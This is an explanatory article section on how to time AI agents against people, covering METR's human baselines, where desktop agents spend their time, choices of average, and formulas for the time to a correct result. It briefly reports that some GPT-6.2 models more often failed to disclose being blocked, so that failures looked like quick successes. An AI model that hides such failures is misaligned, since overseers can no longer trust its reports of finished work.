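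ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that including failed human attempts raised the agents' time horizons by 28–47% but changed their doubling time by less than 10%.

### When nobody is timed

Some tasks have no time from a successful human attempt. In the first version of METR's paper, 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks had none, so METR estimated how long they would take. Estimates are much more common among the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its original suite, but for only 5 of the 31 in the January 2026 revision.

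Timing skilled people on long tasks is expensive. Three successful attempts at a 20-hour task require 60 hours of paid expert work, and failed attempts add to the cost. Contractors whom METR pays for at most eight hours are also unlikely to finish a task that long.

METR's estimates draw on measured times for similar tasks, expert judgement, and the time people took during quality checks, when they worked through a task to confirm it was possible but did not follow the full timing procedure. A quality check is at least a real attempt, although the person doing it may know more about the task than a contractor would. In the January 2026 revision, METR changed the human time estimates for 26 of its existing tasks, about 15% of the original 170.

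Estimates can also be systematically wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of repairs to public software, and its human times are people's estimates of how long each repair would take. When METR's contractors did some of the repairs, they took longer than estimated, and the discrepancy was greatest on the easiest tasks. An error that varies with task length is harder to correct than a uniform one, which researchers could fix by multiplying every estimate by the same number.

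METR faced a similar problem when it wanted to know how much human work went into the 82 recorded improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

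METR calls the figure very uncertain, even though the two methods agree. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The list includes only successful improvements, so anyone estimating from it alone could easily leave out those hours. This could happen with any long research task, because the finished solution usually looks much simpler than the search for it.

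Newsroom America reports that the human times for the longest tasks in METR's November 2026 update are also estimates, but does not explain how METR made them. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and human baselines together in an appendix. For tasks of this length, a reader needs to know how many people finished the task and, if nobody did, how wide a range the estimators considered plausible. Without that information, a task length of 100 hours could mean anything from a week's work to a month's.

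### The objection to METR's sample

Witkin considers the human times the weakest part of METR's research. METR recruited the 140 people in the full HCAST project mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 563 attempts. Witkin calculates that the time-horizon paper had about three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people. He calls the approach "unscientific in the extreme", arguing that three people from one social network can't represent all software engineers, let alone people in general.

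His count is about right. The 286 successes cover 82 tasks with measured times, or about three and a half per task. With so few, one person's time can change the average a lot. In the earlier example, leaving out the person who took six hours lowers the geometric mean of the successes from 3.3 hours to 2.4.

METR's January 2026 note discusses the small number of timings without naming Witkin. It reports that adding random errors to the human times barely changed the overall results. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. But the note also includes a concern from the author's colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

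Thomas Kwa wrote in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) that METR made as few tasks as it could while keeping the margin of error acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to create and it had already spent more than $150,000.

These replies are more convincing for the trend across many tasks than for any single task. Random errors partly cancel across dozens of tasks, but not in a speed ratio for one task. The replies also don't address recruitment. If METR's acquaintances are faster than other skilled programmers, timing more of them will not remove the bias. METR says its times describe skilled professionals new to the project, so it does not need a sample of all engineers. It could still test for bias by recruiting a second group through open advertisements and timing them on some of the same tasks.

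Witkin also objects to paying people by the hour, because those who take longer earn more. Contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate times the average time all contractors had spent on the task. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate times that average.

Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is four hours. The fastest person finishes in three hours and earns $720, made up of $240 in wages, $160 for succeeding and $320 for being first. Someone who succeeds in six hours earns $640. Anyone who might come first therefore has a strong financial incentive to work quickly. A person with no chance of coming first earns $80 for each extra hour, so Witkin has a point about slower workers, provided they have no other paid task waiting. METR noticed contractors abandoning tasks early to start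 others, which is the opposite problem. That would remove slow attempts from the successes and make the measured times too short, whereas Witkin worries that they are too long. It is hard to tell which effect was larger without data on individual contractors.

ErnestScribbler raises a related problem with how METR assigned the work. If the strongest contractors did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had attempted them. This could change both the individual horizons and the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

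## Timing the agent

Timing should start when the harness gives the agent its instruction, with the computer already running and the files in place, and stop when the agent declares the job finished or reaches its limit. People's times include reading the instructions, so an agent's time should include whatever it reads or looks up before its first click. Agent S2, for instance, begins each task by searching a store of past tasks, and sometimes the web, for something similar.

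Deciding when to stop the clock is harder. If an agent saves a correct file after six minutes and spends another three checking it, the elapsed time is nine minutes, because the user can't tell at six minutes that the work is done. An agent can also stop early without having done the job. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that in two of OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026 more often failed to disclose that they were blocked, for example by a missing file. Unless someone checks the result, a run like that looks like a quick success.

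Some runs also include waiting for a person. Suppose a booking agent works for four minutes, asks the customer to approve the payment, waits 30 minutes for an answer, and finishes a minute later. The elapsed time is 35 minutes, but the agent worked for only five. Researchers who log the pauses can report both times. Models differ in how often they ask for approval. The newsletter thezvi quotes a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that GPT-6.2 Astra asks for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. A test with a simulated user who answers at once would leave out most of the delay these requests cause.

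### Adding up the steps

The elapsed time of a run with *n* steps is the set-up time plus the time of each step:

*T* = *s* + Σ (*m*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *n*

Here set-up time, *s*, covers anything the agent does once at the start, such as Agent S2's search. Model time, *m*, is how long the language models take to read their input and write their output. Action time, *a*, covers taking screenshots, moving the pointer, typing and running commands. Waiting time, *w*, covers slow-loading pages, queues at the model company's servers and approval by a person. If set-up takes ten seconds and each of twelve steps takes 20 seconds of model time, one second of action and two of waiting, the run lasts 286 seconds, a little under five minutes.

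Model time consists of *prefill*, when the model reads its whole prompt, followed by *decoding*, when it writes its answer one *token* (a short chunk of text) at a time. Prompts get longer during a run because most harnesses send the model the full history at each step. Abhyankar and colleagues explain that the prompt at step ten includes the screenshots, plans and feedback from the first nine steps. They found that later steps can take three times as long as the first ones.

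If step time rises evenly from *t* to 3*t*, the average step takes 2*t* and a run of *n* steps takes 2*nt*, twice as long as if every step were as quick as the first. For example, 50 steps that rise from 15 to 45 seconds take 25 minutes instead of 12.5. The first 25 of those steps take only about nine minutes, so an agent that found a route half as long would save more than 60% of the time. If step time kept rising at the same rate, a failed run that reached a limit of 100 steps would last 75 minutes, three times as long as the 50-step run.

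Step time doesn't rise this evenly in real runs, and a harness can limit the growth. It can summarise the history or send only the last few steps. Sending only the last few steps keeps step time roughly constant but may drop something the agent needs later, such as an account number it read at step two. Model companies can also store the computation for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed, so that the model only processes what is new. This technique is called *prefix caching*.

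### Where two desktop agents spent their time

OSWorld-Human is the most detailed published account of these delays. The figures here come from the version published at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, but some later papers still quote figures from the first version, which Abhyankar and colleagues posted in June 2025.

The researchers timed two open-source agents on 39 tasks, a subset provided by OSWorld that contains about a tenth of its tasks. Agent S2, limited to 50 steps, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan each step and then check whether the action had worked. GTA1, limited to 100 steps, used OpenAI's o3 to draft four plans in parallel at every step and select which one to follow. In both agents, a much smaller *grounding* model turned the plan into screen coordinates.

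| Share of task time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflecting on the last action | 33.6% | – |
| Judging between plans | – | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Search at the start | 3.1% | – |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Clicking and typing | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Planning and reflection took about 87% of Agent S2's time, and planning and judging took about 97% of GTA1's. These figures are approximate, because the S2 column adds up to only 97% and the paper's text puts GTA1's share at 91–96%. Clicking and typing took less than 2% of the time for either agent, so a faster computer or pointer would have made almost no difference.

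In the planning, reflection and judging calls, reading the prompt took longer than writing the response. Over the 39 tasks, GTA1's planning calls used about 87 million input tokens and produced about 10 million output tokens. In their conference slides, Abhyankar and colleagues report a median of 10,000 to 15,000 prompt tokens that the model had to process from scratch, which they say takes 20 to 30 seconds per step.

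One task asked for a new user account that could log in remotely but reach only one folder. Agent S2 completed it in 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or more than 48 seconds a step. GTA1 needed 54 steps but took almost twice as long. Most of the difference therefore came from the time per step, which the researchers attribute mainly to GTA1's parallel drafts and repeated judging. The drafts may still have been worth the extra time, since GTA1 completed 48.6% of OSWorld tasks and the best version of Agent S2 completed 41.4%, though the two agents also used different models and step limits.

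An agent's speed also depends on what input it receives. Some harnesses add an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of window contents, to each screenshot. Generating the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, and including it could add thousands of tokens to every prompt. The researchers tried it with Agent S2 on one task in each of nine applications. In the image editor GIMP, the tree cut the run from 49 steps to 17. In the LibreOffice spreadsheet, it raised the count from 14 to the 50-step limit, although adding numbered labels to the screenshot then brought it down to 10. Because there was only one task per application, these results are stronger evidence that the choice of input matters than that any particular input is best.

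### Delays that start in one part and show up in another

The shares of time show which component was running, which may not be the one that caused the delay. GTA1's grounding model used less than 2% of the time, but when it clicked in the wrong place, the large models had to plan and judge the step again. In the failed attempt to set Bing as the default search engine, the agent went through ten such loops and wasted 72 of its 100 steps. In another run, it spent 100 steps failing to open a folder, although the plan to click the blue "Open" button was correct.

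Abhyankar and colleagues looked for loops in GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps. They counted two consecutive steps as part of a loop if at least two of four things matched: the text of the plan, the text of the action, the position of the click to within 50 pixels, and the screenshot. Loops caused by grounding errors wasted 66% of the steps. The agent recovered from 54% of the loops, abandoned its approach in 37% and reached the step limit in 9%. When the researchers counted the time lost to these errors as grounding time, grounding's share rose from 2% to 12% and planning's fell from 75% to 67%.

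Planning still took the largest share of the time after that correction. But a team that looked only at the first set of shares might have sped up planning and kept the same grounding model, even though a better one would have removed many of the planning calls.

### Counting unnecessary steps

Two computer science graduate students worked out a short way for a person to complete each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. They checked each other's work and carried out every solution on the virtual machine to confirm that it passed. The tasks needed an average of 2.8 actions in GIMP and 13.2 in spreadsheets. These counts are not a human baseline, because nobody timed the students and they were free to study each task first.

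The researchers then scored the published runs of 16 agents with a *weighted efficiency score*. A failed task earns nothing. A completed task earns the human number of steps divided by the agent's, so a task that needs five steps earns 0.5 if the agent took ten. The average over all tasks is then multiplied by a penalty for slow failures:

WES = (average credit per task) × (1 − average steps in failed tasks ÷ step limit)

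The best agent, Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored 15.6%. It scored 9.6% against a stricter standard that counts several actions as one step if a person could do them from the same view of the screen.

Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Those two numbers are 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they reflect the penalty for failures as well as the extra steps. For example, a hypothetical agent completes 40% of its tasks, always in twice the necessary steps, and uses 30 of its 50 allowed steps on the average failure. Its average credit is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, and the penalty multiplies this by 0.4, for a score of 8%. Dividing 40 by 8 gives five, although the agent took only twice the necessary steps on the tasks it completed. On its own completed tasks, Agent S2 therefore probably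 took less than 2.7 times the necessary steps by the first standard and less than 4.3 times by the second.

The penalty also depends on each agent's step limit. An agent that gives up after 30 steps on average keeps 40% of its credit if the limit is 50 steps and 70% if the limit is 100. The researchers defend this as the fairest policy because a higher limit also lets an agent use more steps, but it makes scores hard to compare between agents with different limits.

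A more basic weakness is that the score counts steps instead of seconds. On the remote-login task, Agent S2 and GTA1 would score about the same, although one took nearly twice as long as the other. The score is most useful for identifying wasted steps when read alongside the elapsed times.

### Taking fewer steps

The most direct remedy is to group actions. To print a document in black and white, for example, the agent can plan the clicks on the tick box and the print button from one screenshot, because both are in the same window. Grouping cuts the average human route for spreadsheet tasks from 13.2 steps to 4.5. At 25 seconds a step, that would take about two minutes instead of five and a half. In Chrome, grouping only cuts the route from 5.8 steps to 4.3, because a click often changes the page and the agent then needs a new screenshot. Grouped actions can also fail, for instance when a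 pop-up covers the second button. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that the planner could attach conditions to later actions, which the small grounding model would then check.

Agents also need to recover from mistakes faster. GTA1 took several steps to detect an error and then tried new actions to undo it, when it could have returned directly to the last correct state. A harness could run the loop test during the task as well as afterwards. The researchers also propose asking the model to provide a way to reverse each action along with the action itself.

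Code can replace dozens of clicks with one step. An agent might need 200 steps to change the date format in 40 files through menus, but only one with a short script, plus perhaps two more to test it and check the output. The model takes longer to write a script than to name a button, so the gain depends on how repetitive the task is. The students' routes mostly don't include scripts, so an agent that writes one can earn more than full credit on a task.

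Running several copies of an agent saves time if the work can be divided. Four copies could each check five of 20 hotels, taking a minute per hotel, and one copy could then merge the lists in two minutes. They would finish in seven minutes, compared with 20 for a single agent, though the total running time would be 22 minutes. The line-spacing job gains nothing from this, because each step depends on the one before. GTA1's parallel drafts were meant to improve each decision rather than save time, and they made every step longer.

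### Faster models and faster serving

Companies have put a lot of work into speed since the models tested in OSWorld-Human came out. Most of the published evidence for late 2026 comes from the companies selling the models, whose claims are about either how fast a model produces tokens or how soon it finishes a task.

OpenAI's Ultrafast mode belongs to the first kind. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then called its most intelligent model, would run up to 14 times as fast as in the standard service and produce up to 750 tokens a second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. If both maximums refer to the same conditions, the standard speed was about 54 tokens a second. In February, OpenAI had claimed more than 1,000 tokens a second for a smaller model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast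 coding model powered by Cerebras*.

OpenAI released an Ultrafast version of GPT-6.1 Sol in October, at up to eight times the standard speed and six times the price, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026). The-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released on 17 November, is up to 4.5 times the standard speed. Each multiple is relative to the standard service for that model, which may itself have sped up, so the lower figure does not show that Ultrafast became slower.

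A model that writes 4.5 times as fast will speed up tasks by a smaller factor. The shares of time in OSWorld-Human allow a rough upper estimate. If planning, reflection and judging all ran 4.5 times as fast, reading included, and everything else stayed the same, Agent S2 would finish about 3.1 times as fast and GTA1 about 4.1 times as fast. The 12-minute line-spacing job would still take roughly three to four minutes. If only the writing sped up, the gain would be smaller, because these agents spent most of their model time reading.

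Newer agents may benefit more. Abhyankar and colleagues expected that as caching spreads and models reason at greater length, writing output would replace reading input as the main delay. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) lists cached input for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October for operating desktop software, at a twentieth of the usual price. The discount suggests large savings in computation but doesn't measure time. OpenAI says both GPT-6.2 models write fewer tokens than their predecessors, which would shorten a run at any serving speed.

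Claims about how quickly a model finishes tasks are closer to what a user needs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the model as suited to jobs such as filling out forms. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra* reports the company's claim that it completes tasks more than three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. This compares OpenAI's models only with each other, not with people. Terra is also weaker on some work, and a failed attempt can take up more time than a slower model would need to succeed. It solved 50.3% of the tasks in a test of command-line coding, and OpenAI recommends the two slower models for the most complex programming.

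Some claims are too vague to use. AInauten's *ChatGPT 6 Officially Launches as Astra* relays a 47% improvement in task completion speed over GPT-6 Astra's predecessor and warns that the numbers are OpenAI's own. A task that took ten minutes would now take 6.8 minutes if speed rose by 47%, but 5.3 minutes if completion time fell by 47%. Multiplying this figure by Terra's would also be a mistake, because the two comparisons may have used different tasks or settings.

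There is little evidence from outside OpenAI. Browser Use, which makes software for web-browsing agents, tested GPT-6.2 Sol and reported 82% success, compared with 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol, at a 35% lower price and a faster speed. thezvi, which relays the result, doesn't say how much faster, so the test supports OpenAI's general claim that the newer model is quicker but not any specific speedup.

### What to record about each run

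Anyone repeating a timing needs to know the exact model and harness, the date, and the service tier, since the same model can now run at two very different speeds. If part of the agent runs on the tester's own machine, the hardware also matters. Abhyankar and colleagues ran their grounding models on a single graphics processor and note that the models' speed depends on both the processor and the serving software.

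Reports of an agent's speed can easily omit the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At its low setting, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 53.8% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of multi-step desktop work, which was higher than its predecessor's score at the maximum setting, according to OpenAI's figures in NewsBricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing*. Timing the old model at maximum and the new one at low would measure the effect of the setting as well as the difference between the models. Terra also made more factual errors at low effort. On OpenAI's test of prompts designed to cause such errors, it made them 16.7% of the time at low effort and 4.3% at maximum, Help Net Security reports. A published time should therefore come from the same setting as the success rate reported with it.

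Researchers should also record the step limit, the number of parallel copies and the length of every wait for a person. When copies run in parallel, researchers need both the elapsed time, which is how long the user waits for the work, and the total running time across all copies, which shows how much computing it took.

One run per task is not enough, because a model can take different steps each time and the servers may be busier in the afternoon than at night. If five successful runs take 6, 7, 7, 8 and 21 minutes, the median is 7 minutes and the average is 9.8, but a tester who ran the task only once might have published 21 minutes. Spreading the runs over several days and publishing the time of every run, with failures marked, lets readers judge how much of a difference between two agents could be due to chance.

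## Computing a fair comparison

Once researchers have timed people and agents on the same tasks, they still have to reduce the times to one figure, and the method they choose can decide which side looks faster. Suppose a skilled person and an agent each complete three tasks:

| | Human | Agent | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 1 min | 5 min | 5 |
| Medium task | 10 min | 10 min | 1 |
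| Long task | 60 min | 12 min | 0.2 |
| Total | 71 min | 27 min | 0.38 |

Three correct calculations give different results. The mean of the three speed ratios is 6.2/3, or about 2.1, so the agent appears to take about twice as long as the person. The geometric mean is the cube root of 5 × 1 × 0.2, which is 1, so they appear equally fast. The ratio of the total times is 27/71, or 0.38, which makes the agent 2.6 times as fast.

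### What each average answers

The mean of the ratios estimates how many times as long as a human the agent will take on a task picked at random. However, dividing the human times by the agent's can reverse the comparison. The ratios become 0.2, 1 and 5, and their mean is again 2.1, but now the agent appears to be twice as fast. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) gives a similar example from computing, in which one system is 2.6 times faster or 2.6 times slower than another depending on which is in the numerator.

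The geometric mean of the time ratios leads to the same conclusion whether the agent's time is divided by the person's or the person's by the agent's. It measures the factor by which the agent's time typically differs from the person's. Fleming and Wallace recommended it for this kind of data in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986). But it treats the four minutes lost on the short task as cancelling the 48 minutes saved on the long one, so it doesn't help someone plan a working day.

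For that purpose the ratio of totals is better, because it compares how long each worker needs for the whole set. It equals the mean of the speed ratios weighted by human time, so the long task has 85% of the weight. The mix of tasks therefore has to be realistic. If an office does the short task 100 times and the other two once each, the totals become 170 minutes for the person and 522 for the agent, and the agent takes about three times as long.

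Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the choice of average depends on what the reader wants to minimise. The arithmetic mean of the times is appropriate if a minute saved is worth the same on any task, and comparing these means is the same as comparing total times. The geometric mean is appropriate if a 10% saving is worth the same on any task. Computer designers have argued about this for decades, and Nematallah found that most papers at one of their main conferences in 2023 did not state which average they used.

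The choice of mean also affects comparisons between agents. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how much faster agents can make existing programs run. Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup (2.13 times), but GPT-6 Astra comes first on a score that ranks models in the same order as the harmonic mean (the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals).

In real data, the choice of average may affect the result less than other sources of uncertainty do. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed a METR study in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 software issues, some with AI tools and some without. Developers were 19% slower with AI by the geometric mean and 24% slower by the ratio of means. Both estimates had error ranges from about zero to 40% or more, so the choice of average mattered less than the small number of developers.

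That study also could not produce a speed ratio for any single issue, because developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the issues. Tests that time an agent and a person separately on the same task avoid this problem.

Researchers should use the same kind of average for agent and human times. METR, for example, combines human times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow runs than an arithmetic mean does. Dividing an arithmetic mean of agent times by that figure would make the agent look slower, relative to people, than it was.

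### Failed attempts

Many comparisons include only the tasks that both sides completed, which usually favours the agent because it leaves out the time spent on tasks the agent failed. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes for each of ten tasks. The agent completes six of them in five minutes each and fails the other four, reaching a 20-minute limit each time. On the six tasks that both completed, the agent is six times as fast. But it ran for 110 minutes in total, and the person still has to spend 120 minutes on the four it failed. Completing all ten therefore takes 230 minutes instead of 300, so delegating is only about 1.3 times as fast, not counting time spent checking the agent's work.

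The tasks that both the agent and the humans complete are also likely to be ones that suit the agent. A task full of unreadable scans would slow the agent down, but it drops out of the comparison if the agent fails it. The bias can favor humans instead if they fail tasks that the agent completes, so a fair comparison has to count both agent and human failures.

Restricting the comparison to tasks that both agents and people completed does not always change the ratio much. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that agents took 88.6% less time than people across all tasks and 88.3% less on those both completed. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than people's, and neither time figure includes the time needed to fix the agents' failures.

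Including failed runs in a simple average can be just as misleading. If the agent in the example had given up after one minute on each of its four failures, its average would have fallen to 3.4 minutes per task, less than it takes to complete one. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports running times for two coding agents, one built on a small model and the other on a larger one. An average run took 64 seconds with the small model and 226 with the larger one. Dividing the total running time by the number of solved runs gives 496 seconds for the small model and 589 for the larger one, which reduces the small model's speed advantage from 3.5 times to 1.2 times. The larger model could also solve every task that the small one solved.

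Other agents fail slowly. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit, 79% of unsuccessful runs were still going when time ran out, and in 19% the agent stopped early. An average that leaves out failures would make these agents look faster, while one that includes them would depend heavily on the 90-minute limit.

Researchers who compare problem-solving software often use a *penalised average runtime*, which counts each timed-out run as *k* times the limit. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) tried penalties of 1, 2 and 10 and found that its methods ranked the same under all three. A comparison with people can depend more on the penalty. In the ten-task example, the agent averages 11, 19 or 83 minutes under those three penalties, and the person averages 30. Because the penalty is arbitrary, it is better to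 work out how much time the person who delegated the task loses when the agent fails.

### Time to a correct result

Suppose a person gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task themselves if the agent got it wrong. The agent takes *a* minutes, checking takes *v*, and doing the task by hand takes *h*. The agent succeeds with probability *p*.

With probability *p*, the work is finished after *a* + *v* minutes. Otherwise it takes *a* + *v* + *h*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected time to a correct result:

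*T* = *p*(*a* + *v*) + (1 − *p*)(*a* + *v* + *h*) = *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*

If an agent needs 12 minutes for a job that takes a person 30, and checking the result takes 4, then delegation at a 70% success rate takes 12 + 4 + 0.3 × 30 = 25 minutes on average. At a 50% success rate it takes 31 minutes, one more than doing the job by hand. Delegation breaks even when *T* = *h*, which gives *p* = (*a* + *v*)/*h* = 16/30, or about 0.53. The agent's speed ratio is 0.4 at both success rates.

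The 25 minutes is an average of two outcomes. The job takes 16 minutes 70% of the time and 46 minutes the other 30%, so someone with a deadline in 40 minutes might sensibly do it by hand.

The person's own time follows a different formula, because they can do something else while the agent runs:

*P* = *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*

The person spends an average of 13 minutes at a 70% success rate and 19 at 50%. Delegation saves the person's time when the success rate *p* exceeds *v*/*h*, which is 0.13 here. At a 50% success rate, the result arrives a minute later on average, but the person gains 11 minutes for other work. If writing the request takes three minutes, both totals rise by three minutes, and the break-even success rate rises to 0.63 for elapsed time and 0.23 for the person's time.

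*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used the first formula to estimate how much time OpenAI's models could save on 220 professional tasks. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task by their own estimates, and checking a result took 109 minutes. Counting only running time, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts. But graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time, and treating the rest as failures cut the speedup to 1.12 times. GPT-4o, an older model, was 327 times as fast as the experts by running time alone, but once failures were counted, using it took longer than working without it.

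The 1.12 times speedup is probably too low, because work can be usable without being better than an expert's. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing results, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If people redid only that share of the losing work, the speedup would be about 2.2 times. Lijo points out that even if they never had to redo anything, the speedup could not exceed 404/(4.5 + 109), or about 3.6 times, because the expert still has to check every result. For the 30-minute job, the same limit is 30/16, or about 1.9 times.

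### When the check misses an error

Both formulas assume that the person catches every error and that doing the job by hand always works. The first assumption matters more, because a careless check makes delegation look faster by leaving out the 30-minute repair for each missed error.

Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within *v* minutes is 1 − e^(−*v*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, the four-minute check in the example catches only 55% of errors. At a 70% success rate, the expected time falls from 25 minutes to 21, but about 13 in every 100 jobs are delivered with an undetected error. Catching 95% of errors would take 15 minutes of checking and raise the expected time for delegation to 35.6 minutes, which is longer than doing the job by hand.

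The quick check saves 14.6 minutes per job compared with the thorough one but lets through 12 more errors per 100 jobs. It is therefore worth using only if a missed error takes less than 14.6/0.12 minutes, or about two hours, to deal with later. Lijo calls this threshold the *break-even defect cost* and recommends reporting it whenever a tool saves time but adds errors.

There is good evidence that people miss errors. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those working without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, about 30% less, but were right only 60% of the time. Once the time to correct wrong answers is included, using GPT-4 saved time only if each correction took less than about 47 minutes.

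How carefully someone checks also depends on how much they trust the agent. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief had nine figures, and 30% contained one wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. People might behave differently, but *v* is not a fixed property of a task. In Lijo's model, a sensible person checks less as the agent improves, and each tenfold drop in the error rate saves the same amount of checking time (11.5 minutes if κ is five). The saving is constant only under the search curve he assumed.

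Checking an AI's work can take longer than doing the work without AI. Wang and colleagues found that people who handed a whole task to AI took 17.7% longer than those who worked without it, partly because they had to verify and debug the results. But judging by their percentages, only about three of the 48 human recordings involved handing over a whole task, and they note that less expert workers were more likely to do so.

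### When a second attempt fails too

Instead of doing a failed job by hand, the person can run the agent again. If every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier ones, up to *n* attempts followed by manual work take:

*T*ₙ = (*a* + *v*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)/*p* + (1 − *p*)ⁿ*h*

At a 70% success rate, allowing a second attempt cuts the expected time from 25 minutes to 23.5. With no limit on attempts, the formula simplifies to (*a* + *v*)/*p*, which gives 22.9 minutes. Using this version, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated GPT-5's speedup at 1.39 times, up from 1.12. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, describes the same calculation with money instead of time. The result, called the *cost-of-pass*, is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success.

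In practice, the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same job are often correlated. Suppose the agent's 70% success rate means that it always succeeds on seven jobs in ten and always fails on the other three. A second attempt then wastes 16 minutes every time, and the expected time rises to 29.8 minutes instead of falling to 23.5. Agents partly behave this way. For example, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks near its time horizon.

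Patwardhan and colleagues instead expect later attempts to do better in practice than the formula predicts, because they think a professional would rewrite the request after seeing what went wrong and would check the second result faster. That is plausible when the first request was unclear, but rewriting it won't help an agent that cannot read the file. Researchers can test whether attempts are independent by running each task several times and reporting how often the agent succeeds on a second attempt after failing the first.

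### Giving both sides the same time

Some work has no natural finishing point. A programmer who has made a program 20% faster can keep trying for 25%, so the time to completion depends on when they decide to stop. Researchers can instead give people and agents the same amount of time and compare their scores.

In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, its set of AI research problems. Lovely reports in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that agents beat the experts when both had two hours, but the median expert won when given more time. At eight hours, the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts. METR had put only limited effort into setting up the agents and expected them to do much better with more work. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are two years old.

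A single speed ratio can be meaningless for open-ended work because the ratio can depend on the target score. Suppose an agent scores 40 points after one hour and only 50 after eight, while a person scores 10 after one hour, 40 after four and 70 after eight. The agent is four times as fast to reach 40 points, but it does not reach 60 within the eight hours. According to METR's review, the ratio is the same for every target only if the two score curves have the same shape and differ by a constant factor in time.

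### Giving both sides the same money

An hour of an agent's time costs a very different amount from an hour of an expert's, and the agent can also run experiments on expensive computers. Comparing total spending accounts for both expenses.

The delegation formula also works with costs instead of minutes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost. If checking costs another 10% and a person redoes the half that fail, the total is 3 + 10 + 50, or 63% of the human cost. At that success rate, making the agent more reliable could save much more than making it cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether agents' costs are growing faster than their horizons, which would make the newest agents less competitive with people. Redwood Research answers that the cost relative to people has not risen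 as models have improved.

For open-ended work, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon* in July, defined as the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Spending less than this favors the agent, while spending more favors the person. The measure assumes that agents improve quickly at first but plateau sooner than people do, as they did on RE-Bench.

METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest. Each run started from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds, and METR spent up to $10,000 per run. Every agent had continuous access to 32 graphics processors, and experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

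METR assumed that each 1% improvement takes a human 16 hours at $150 an hour, a cost it rounded to $2,500. The 16-hour figure has less independent support than The Decoder suggests when it says two methods agreed. The interviews implied about 14 hours and the AI model's estimates only 10, and METR then scaled up the AI's estimates to match the contributors' own.

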